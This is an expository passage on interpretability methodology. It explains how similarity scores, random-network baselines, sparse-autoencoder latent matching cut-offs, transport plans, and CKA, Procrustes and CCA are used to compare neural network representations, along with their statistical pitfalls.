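Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, try to remove a shared cause by calculation. For n inputs, let K be the n × n table of similarities between all pairs of inputs in one layer, and let K₀ be the same table for the raw inputs, such as the pixels of the images. The method subtracts the multiple of K₀ that fits K best:

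K′ = K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. After doing this for both networks, one compares the two remainders with RSA or CKA as usual. (CKA needs one more step, which removes negative eigenvalues from K′.)

The researchers illustrated the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 20 images. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks, compared with 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

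In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one image dataset with a network trained on another, and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified none of the pairs with one way of randomizing the weights and 28% with another. Corrected CKA identified all of them in that block, but at most 4% from the fifth block on. Deep layers may depend on pixels in ways that subtracting a multiple of K₀ cannot capture, or the trained networks may really differ there, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

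The correction can also subtract too much. Two networks that both learn to register the brightness of an image share a feature, but K₀ also includes similarity in brightness.

### What an untrained network already contains

Two networks with random weights can have a CKA score of 0.99, which is a good reason to include such networks as a baseline. Researchers keep the architecture and the data, replace the learned weights with random ones, and repeat the analysis. If the trained networks match better than the random ones, the architecture and data alone cannot explain the match, so training must have contributed.

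*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues for making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested, so it found some where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

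The paper's equivalent of the salmon is BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it does not solve the problem in general. In a further experiment on 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" often reveal the sentiment.

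Other features gave different results. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. For place names in Pythia-160M, probes on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The baseline for this test kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the later layers, which reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model ended clearly above that, so its later layers had contributed something beyond the embeddings. But probes that find sentiment in two models may both be picking up the same words, so their success does not show that both models learned to represent sentiment.

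The proposed test works like the permutation test for a whole search, but uses random networks instead of shuffled data. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048.

The paper calls this a low bar because of a deeper problem, *non-identifiability*, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who explains this network by A alone, and an identical network by B alone, would wrongly conclude that the two work differently. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1 even though B is still 0, so B alone can't explain the output. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation by A alone in the same way.

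The paper therefore recommends more than a better baseline. It says researchers should state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, with estimates of uncertainty. The paper argues that better methods would not make these steps unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

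### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs can also produce convincing results on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomized versions of each. For the first version, they redrew all the weights from normal distributions with the same means and variances as the trained weights. For the second, they kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. The third was the model before its first training step.

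They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent, and the researchers scored its judgments by AUROC. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. In a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores were close to the chance level of 0.5.

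Random weights still turn the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, and the control suggests that this raises the scores. Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low when the latent responds to only one or a few. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. The randomized models generally had lower entropy, and their latents did not become more complex in later layers.

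Two random transformers with the same vocabulary could therefore each have a latent for "papers". The two latents would be active on the same tokens and could have a correlation near 1. Neither a shuffle test nor a correction for multiple comparisons would reject the match. Both networks represent the word, but only because it was in the input.

The findings vary by model. For the smallest Pythia model, the randomized versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are.

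The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, replies that the result is more likely due to poor automatic descriptions than to a failure of SAEs. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove learned features, not that SAEs fail. But better descriptions would not solve the problem for matching, because the two latents for "papers" would match without any description.

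The comparison also depends on how researchers randomize the network. The versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained models more closely than the versions from before training did, perhaps because their weights were similar in size to the trained ones. A match that is stronger only than the one found with an untrained network may therefore reflect only the size of the weights.

### Rotations, random directions and artificial data

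Gurnee and colleagues measured excess correlation against a random-rotation baseline, made by multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix of random normal numbers, which is approximately a rotation when the layer is wide. A signal spread across much of the layer, as position may be, survives this mixing and raises the baseline, but a signal in one neuron does not. If a layer had 4,096 independent, equally variable neurons, even a neuron with a perfect counterpart there would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the best of 4,096 mixtures. Beating this baseline shows that the two networks' axes line up better than arbitrary directions would, but two neurons that respond to commas can beat it easily. Networks that fail the test may still share features along directions that are not axes.

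For SAEs, researchers can fix the latents' directions at random and train only the remaining parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this baseline on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with two variants, one that fixes the encoder's weights and one that lets directions move a limited distance from their random starting points. The baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). But the version with limited movement is far from random, because it only requires a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component of length up to 0.6.

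Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay near their starting points in ordinary training too, so two SAEs with the same random initialization can have similar decoders without having learned anything in common. Suppose each direction ends with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point but otherwise moves in an unrelated way. Latents with the same starting point will then have a decoder cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Researchers comparing SAEs for a model and its fine-tuned successor should therefore use different seeds, or measure how much of the similarity comes from the shared start.

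Directions can also agree because a layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Gemma-2-2B's layers have 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 directions drawn uniformly at random from that space will have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given direction. If all the directions lay in the same 50 dimensions, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.55. So a fairer baseline uses random directions drawn with the covariance of the real activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did in some of their SAEs.

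*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses both SAEs with random decoders and SAEs trained on artificial activations as baselines. The artificial activations are drawn from a normal distribution with the real layer's covariance, so they vary as much in every direction as the real ones do, but they contain no clusters for particular objects or textures. If SAEs trained on real activations match each other better than those trained on artificial ones, covariance alone cannot explain the difference. A very simple cluster still could, such as one produced by a plain white background in many images.

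A random SAE should also be active about as often as the real one, which is hard to arrange. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of 131,072 directions, using a single activation threshold to equalize the average number of active latents per token. The averages were close, at 122.6 and 127.8, but the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active on the sample used to set the threshold. If a real SAE beats such a baseline, part of the difference may come from how activity is distributed rather than from what the latents represent.

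### Shuffling the matches among trained units

The baselines with random directions or artificial data don't test whether a latent's match is better than another trained latent would be. To test this, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* keeps the trained SAEs and shuffles the matches among 128 sampled latents, so that each gets another's match. Lan and colleagues' shuffle of latent pairs works on the same principle. Beating this baseline shows that the matching rule selects suitable partners. But most shuffled partners will be unrelated, so even a fur detector matched with a dog detector could beat it. Comparing each match with the runner-up, or with latents that are active about equally often on related inputs, would be a harder test.

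The ablation study also requires the share of matched pairs that pass its test to exceed the share of control pairs that pass, q, by more than the smaller of 0.1 and (1 − q)/2. If 50% of control pairs pass, more than 60% of matched pairs must pass, and if 90% of control pairs pass, more than 95% of matched pairs must. Without such a minimum, a difference of a few percentage points could be statistically significant with 2,560 matched pairs per setting but too small to matter.

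| Baseline | Statement rejected | Claim still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The units or layers have no relation at all | The relation is more than a shared response to commas, position or the layout of the data |
| Shuffling within groups, or subtracting input similarity | The chosen input property explains the whole match, as far as the adjustment captures it | No other shared cause explains it |
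| Random rotation of the layer | Single neurons match no better than arbitrary mixtures | The neurons respond to the same feature, and training produced the match |
| Randomly initialized networks | Inputs and architecture alone produce a match this good | Both networks learned the same feature |
| Artificial data with the same covariance | The layer's covariance alone produces the match | The match reflects more than simple clusters in the data |
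| SAE with random directions | Learned directions match no better than random ones | The directions correspond to features, and a shared starting point played no part |
| Matches shuffled among trained units | Any other trained unit would match as well | The match is the same feature and not a related one |

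## Where to draw the line between a match and a non-match

Even when similarity scores beat a baseline, researchers must still choose how high a score must be for two units to count as the same. Scores vary continuously, so a claim such as "30% of features are shared" depends on that cut-off. Its effect is easiest to see in SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model from different seeds, because differences between models cannot explain a low percentage of shared features.

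### Shares from 9% to 94% at the same cut-off

The 30% figure comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Their SAEs had about 131,000 latents each and reconstructed the output of a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. In the published version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run the Hungarian method twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder weights, which determine when each latent is active. Two latents count as shared if both runs pair them and both cosines are at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents meet this rule.

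EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explained in a blog post that the cut-off of 0.7 was chosen because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two runs disagree. That is a good reason to trust the pairs above the cut-off, but not to dismiss the pairs below it. The average cosine where the two runs agreed was 0.72, so the cut-off falls near the middle of the group it should capture, and a small shift could move many pairs across it. The post also gives 53% for Pythia-160M where the paper gives 42%, although the rule and the size of the SAEs are the same.

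In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used the same cut-off and found matches for 94% of latents. They paired each latent in one GPT-2 SAE with the latent in another SAE of the same size that had the closest decoder direction, and several latents could have the same partner. This looser rule probably explains little of the gap between the two studies, since Paulo and Belrose also tried closest matches and got nearly the same share as with the Hungarian method.

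The design of the SAE matters more. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which keep activity sparse by penalizing the sum of the latents' activations. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared the two designs on GPT-2 at about 60 active latents per token. In ReLU SAEs, 81% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the SAEs trained with other seeds, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs. But the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance in GPT-2's activations, 83% compared with 89%.

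Even among TopK SAEs, the share of matching features varies widely. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) applied the Hungarian method to decoder directions with a cut-off of 0.7. The share was as high as 71% for Pythia 1.4B and as low as 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figure is well below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, although their rule is stricter. Training length may partly explain this, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap between seeds. They also found that larger dictionaries reduce it.

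| Study | SAEs | Matching rule | Share at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, ReLU | Closest decoder direction | 94% |
| Cho and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, TopK | Hungarian, decoder | 61–71% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK | Hungarian, encoder and decoder must agree | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | Hungarian, encoder and decoder must agree | 30% |
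| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | Hungarian, decoder | 9–11% |

To isolate the effect of the cut-off, one has to vary it while keeping the SAEs fixed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, first counting every latent for which the encoder and decoder runs agreed, then only those whose cosines also exceeded 0.7.

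| SAE type and training tokens | Both runs agree, any cosine | Both runs agree, cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, either two thirds of the latents have a counterpart or almost none do, depending on the threshold for a match. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active latents to a batch of tokens instead of to each token.

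However, the higher figures may be inflated. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (1507 in one pair). With thousands of latents in each SAE, this is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Some of the agreement may come from those shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which probably made it easier to match its latents across layers, as an earlier study did.

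### What a cosine of 0.7 rules out

The chance level for decoder cosines follows from the same argument as the chance level for correlations, with the number of dimensions d in place of the number of observations. The best of m random directions therefore reaches about

√(2 ln m / d)

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. For an SAE with 24,576 latents, the formula gives √(2 × 10.1 / 768), or about 0.16. Over all 604 million pairs between two such SAEs, the best match expected by chance is about 0.23. The probability that any of these pairs reaches 0.7 by chance is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰.

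A cut-off of 0.7 easily excludes chance matches, and a much lower one would too. Chance matches are closer when directions are confined to fewer dimensions, but 24,576 random directions would have to lie in only about 25 dimensions before the best match for a given direction typically reached 0.7. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.1, while the matched latents of the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE had an average decoder cosine of 0.454. Most of the 97.8% of latents that failed the test were therefore probably related to their partners.

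Even if a cosine of 0.7 rules out a chance match, it doesn't show that two latents do the same thing. When two directions have a cosine of 0.7, 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other, and 51% lies at right angles to it. Later layers may respond to either part. As described earlier, even latents with a cosine of 0.98 can push the output in opposite directions.

Latents that combine several features show how arbitrary the line can be. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents colours and shapes. A small SAE might have one latent for "blue" and one for "square", while a larger SAE has a latent for "blue square", because activating one latent instead of two is sparser. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it matches both at a cut-off of 0.7 but neither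 at 0.72. A combination of three equal parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new at either cut-off, even though the smaller SAE already represents everything in it. Leask and colleagues found such combinations in GPT-2, including a latent for Albert Einstein that they broke down into parts such as science, famous people and German.

*Feature absorption* causes similar problems. Suppose one SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", a second SAE may use a single latent to represent both the word and its first letter, leaving its starts-with-L latent off. Suvorikova and colleagues show why training favours this. If the two separate latents each have an activation of 1 and their directions are perpendicular, a combined latent can reproduce their sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore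 falls from 2 to about 1.41, while the reconstruction stays the same.

The combined latent is active only on "lion", but its direction depends on the relative strength of the two contributions. If they are equal, its cosine with the original "lion" direction is 0.71. If the starts-with-L contribution is twice as strong, the cosine with "lion" falls to 0.45, and the cosine with "starts with L" rises to 0.89. A decoder cut-off of 0.7 would then match a latent for one word with a latent for every word starting with L.

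### Reappearance across many seeds

Comparing two seeds gives each latent only one chance to be matched. Paulo and Belrose extended their comparison to nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match. Some latents must therefore be much easier to find again than others.

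*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. It estimates the *reappearance probability* of each latent in one SAE as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that latent. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.05.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, which is also the share of latents expected to match when comparing two seeds. But latents varied widely. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% lay in between. Longer training shrank the unstable group at first, but its share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

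Raising the cut-off made the stable group smaller and the unstable group larger for every type of SAE in the study, but it did not change how the types ranked. Over a wide range of cut-offs, the stable group collapsed when the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore expose some of the meaningless ones that description scores miss.

Stable latents were also active more often, on about 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

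An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. If several features lie in one plane of the activation space, different sets of directions within that plane can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so each SAE may learn a different set. The researchers tested this with artificial 32-dimensional data in which 80 features had their own directions and another 20 shared a plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

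The real SAEs show signs of the same mechanism. The unstable latents' directions effectively occupied about 59–65% of the dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The main dimensions they occupied in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents of the others, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of any direction on average. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, which is better evidence. The study does not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

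### Similar performance with different latents

If several sets of directions work equally well, two SAEs can perform alike without having the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same directions as the data grow if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same directions. Features that share a plane can violate this condition.

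In experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different amounts of data, SAEs trained on far less data came close to the 500-million-token reference in reconstruction. The gap was modest at 5 million tokens and usually very small at 25 or 50 million. Scores for predicting a concept from a single latent were also similar across all amounts of data. Other scores, such as those for automatic descriptions and for removing knowledge of a topic, rose in some settings and fell in others. Over the same range, the share of strictly matched latents in the BatchTopK SAEs rose from 2% to 29%. An SAE's good performance is therefore no evidence that another training run would find the same latents.

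### Three ways to handle the cut-off

The simplest improvement is to plot the share of matched latents at every cut-off. If pairs fall into two well-separated groups, the curve is flat between them, and any cut-off there gives the same share. If the curve is steep around 0.7, readers can see that a small change in the cut-off would change the headline figure a lot.

Some studies avoid a cut-off by averaging each latent's best cosine. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) reports averages above 0.92 between SAEs of different sizes in the early layers of a model of molecules. An average that high allows few unmatched latents, but a middling average such as 0.6 could mean that every latent has a cosine of 0.6, or that half have 1 and half have 0.2.

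Researchers can also *fix the cut-off beforehand*, which stops them from choosing the value that gives the most striking result but doesn't make the value meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* took its 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, who had chosen it after exploring their GPT-2 SAEs and used 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. One example pair in Ghosh and colleagues, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, has an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. The automatic description of one latent mentions medical topics, while the other's mentions mathematical expressions and code. This is only one pair, and the descriptions are machine-written, but it shows why a cut-off of 0.4 needs further support.

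Leask and colleagues used a different cut-off for each model because they fitted it to an outcome. They took latents one at a time from a larger SAE, added each to a smaller one, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement suggests that the latent contributes something the smaller SAE lacks. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents the same thing, and the sum now includes it twice. The cosine similarity that best separated the two cases was about 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

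By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were new compared with an SAE half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%.

A fitted cut-off has a clear meaning only for the outcome that researchers fitted it to. A small part of a direction may hardly affect reconstruction and still have a large effect on the model's output. For claims about behaviour, the effect of ablation would be a better outcome to use. Researchers should also choose the cut-off on one set of latents and report the share that match on another. The same applies to crosscoders, where the usual cut-off is on the relative lengths of a latent's decoder directions in the two models.

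### Dividing a latent among several counterparts

All these methods sort pairs into matches and non-matches, which works badly when a latent has several partial counterparts. One cause of partial counterparts is *feature splitting*, the splitting of latents described earlier. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. Suvorikova and colleagues handle such cases with a *transport plan*, which can partly match a latent with each of several others.

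Suppose SAE A has two latents, one for base64 and one for French, with equal energy (mean squared activation). SAE B has the same French latent, but its base64 latent is split in two. One activates on letters and has three quarters of the original latent's energy, and the other activates on digits and has the remaining quarter.

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. In A, the weights are 0.5 for base64 and 0.5 for French. In B, they are 0.375 for letters, 0.125 for digits and 0.5 for French.
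2. Give each pair a cost of 2 × (1 − activation similarity). The cost is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that are never active together. The base64 latent has a similarity of √0.75, or 0.87, with the letters latent and √0.25, or 0.5, with the digits latent, so the costs are 0.27 and 1. The two French latents cost 0, and every other pair costs 2.
3. Consider every way of moving the weight of A's latents to B's latents so that each latent in A sends exactly its own weight and each latent in B receives exactly its own.
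4. Choose the plan with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of the amounts moved, each multiplied by its cost.

The cheapest plan is:

| | Letters | Digits | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The base64 latent sends 75% of its weight to the letters latent and 25% to the digits latent. A one-to-one rule would have paired base64 with letters and counted digits as new. The total cost measures how much the two SAEs differ as a whole, and it is 0.375 × 0.27 + 0.125 × 1 ≈ 0.23. More than half of it comes from the digits latent, which has only an eighth of the energy.

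Real SAEs show a similar imbalance. In six combinations of model and SAE size, the strongest latents, which together had half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the total cost, while the weakest, which together had a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%.

In practice, Suvorikova and colleagues add a small penalty that spreads the weight more evenly, which guarantees a single best plan and makes it easier to compute. They compared two small SAEs trained on a model of children's stories, and looked at two latents whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the weight the second received. The second therefore looks like a broader latent that includes the first. A single similarity score for the pair would not show which is broader.

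The plan can also describe absorption. Suppose a fifth of the starts-with-L latent's energy falls on the word "lion". In a simplified model with only the latents involved, the plan assigns 80% of that latent's weight to its narrower counterpart and 20% to the latent that has absorbed the rest. It assigns all of the "lion" latent's weight to the absorbing latent.

Graded matching still requires some arbitrary choices. The plan must assign all the weight, so a latent with no real counterpart still gets partners, though dissimilar ones. To report how much of a latent has a good counterpart, researchers must decide which partners are similar enough, which is another cut-off. The result also depends on the text and the similarity measure they use. In an example of absorption that Suvorikova and colleagues constructed, replacing activation similarity with causal similarity made the opposite plan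 optimal.

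## Comparing whole layers with CKA and Procrustes

Matching units one by one leaves many decisions to the researcher. Many studies avoid them by comparing two whole layers and reporting a single number, most commonly centred kernel alignment (CKA) or Procrustes distance. Both work for layers of different widths and need no cut-off for individual units. But they measure how similarly two layers arrange a set of inputs overall, so two layers can score above 0.99 even though one lacks a feature the other has.

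### The two formulas

Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two layers, with one row for each of the same n inputs and one column for each neuron. Researchers subtract each column's mean before computing CKA or Procrustes scores.

CKA starts from similarities between inputs. The table XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and its entry for two inputs is the dot product of their activation vectors. The entry is positive if both inputs push the layer away from its average in roughly the same direction, and negative if they push it in opposite directions. YYᵀ is the same table for the other layer. *Linear CKA* is the cosine between the two tables:

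CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

As before, ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought CKA into wide use, show that one can get the same number by comparing neurons instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

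Each entry of YᵀX is n times the covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other. CKA adds up the squares of all these covariances, whereas a best-match search keeps only the highest correlation for each neuron. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between inputs. They gave similar results in most of the paper's experiments, and nearly all later studies use the linear version.

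Procrustes distance treats each layer's activations as a cloud of n points and turns one cloud until it fits the other as closely as possible. Researchers first divide each matrix by its own norm, so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The squared distance is then

d² = min ‖X − YR‖² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections R, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. The best R has an exact solution, so there is no need to search for it. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. *Geometric Stability* (2026) turns the distance into a similarity, 1 − d²/2, which is 1 for clouds of the same shape and 0 for layers whose neurons are all uncorrelated with each other's.

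### Why neither score can identify a feature

Rotating a layer, reflecting it, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activations by the same number changes neither the CKA nor the Procrustes score. This is sensible for comparing networks trained from different seeds, since nothing in training gives two networks the same neuron order. But it also discards the information needed to match a single unit.

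Suppose one layer has a neuron for cats and a neuron for cars, uncorrelated and with equal variance. In another layer, one neuron responds to the sum of the two signals and the other to their difference. The second layer is the first one rotated by 45 degrees, so CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1. Yet no neuron in either layer has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in the other. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) replaces the rotation with a transport plan between neurons, so that the score depends on what individual neurons respond to.

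A score below 1 does not show which features differ between the layers. Procrustes also produces a rotation R, which researchers can use to map a direction from one layer to the other, as Alpman and Altun did with their probes. But R is the best fit across all directions together, so it can still map a particular direction to the wrong place.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) allows even more freedom. It finds a weighted mix of neurons in each layer so that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of mixes, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one layer has no dimensions left. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations. Because CCA can reweight neurons freely, its result stays the same under any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. One argument for this invariance is that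 the next layer could undo such a map with its own weights, so the network could still compute the same thing.

Kornblith and colleagues object that stretching a layer's activations affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks trained from different seeds tend to share those directions. CCA would give the same score to a pair of networks that share only their highest-variance directions as to a pair that share only their lowest-variance directions.

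CCA also fails when layers have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Some weighted sum of such a layer's neurons can reproduce any pattern across those inputs, so CCA finds a perfect fit between any two of these layers, whatever they represent. With fewer dimensions, unrelated layers still score above zero. If each has d dimensions, their average squared correlation over n inputs is about d/n, so two unrelated 500-dimensional layers would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs.

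### How CKA became the standard

Before 2019, studies based on CCA and on matching neurons suggested that the middle layers of networks with different seeds have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault and proposed a check. If two networks differ only in seed, the fourth layer of one should be most similar to the fourth layer of the other.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity scores on ten image classifiers with ten layers each, counting how often each score matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression from one layer to the other 45.4%, and several versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The scores differed much less for transformers, where all of them did better than guessing.

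CKA also revealed a problem within single networks. In a classifier made eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that these layers did not improve accuracy, which stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

These results support claims that one layer corresponds to another, but they are much weaker evidence that two networks share a particular feature. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks agreed on were mainly the few with the largest variance. In a 64-neuron layer just before the output, the networks shared about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of image categories. A high CKA score there could mean little more than that both networks had learned to separate those categories.

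### The score of two unrelated layers

Like a best match, a CKA score needs a baseline, because ordinary CKA is above zero even for unrelated layers. Suppose X and Y both have d columns and all their entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected score can be calculated from the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ.

1. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, a sum of d squares, so it is about d in both tables.
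2. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive. Its average is 0 and its average square is d.
3. In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal products contribute about nd². The off-diagonal products cancel out, because the layers are unrelated.
4. In the denominator, the diagonal contributes the same nd². The roughly n² off-diagonal entries are now multiplied by themselves, so they no longer cancel, and contribute about n²d.

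The score is therefore about

nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The ratio d/(n + d), for d dimensions and n inputs, is 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many dimensions as inputs. For layers of different widths, the value is the square root of the product of the two layers' ratios.

| Inputs | Chance level, 768 dimensions | Chance level, 4,096 dimensions |
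|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Real layers do better than this table suggests, because their activations vary much more along some directions than others. The relevant number is then the *effective dimensionality*,

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible in turn. If all d variances are equal, γ is d, and if one is far larger than the rest, γ is close to 1. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives a chance level of γ/(n + γ). Dependence between inputs, such as neighbouring tokens, works in the other direction and raises the chance level.

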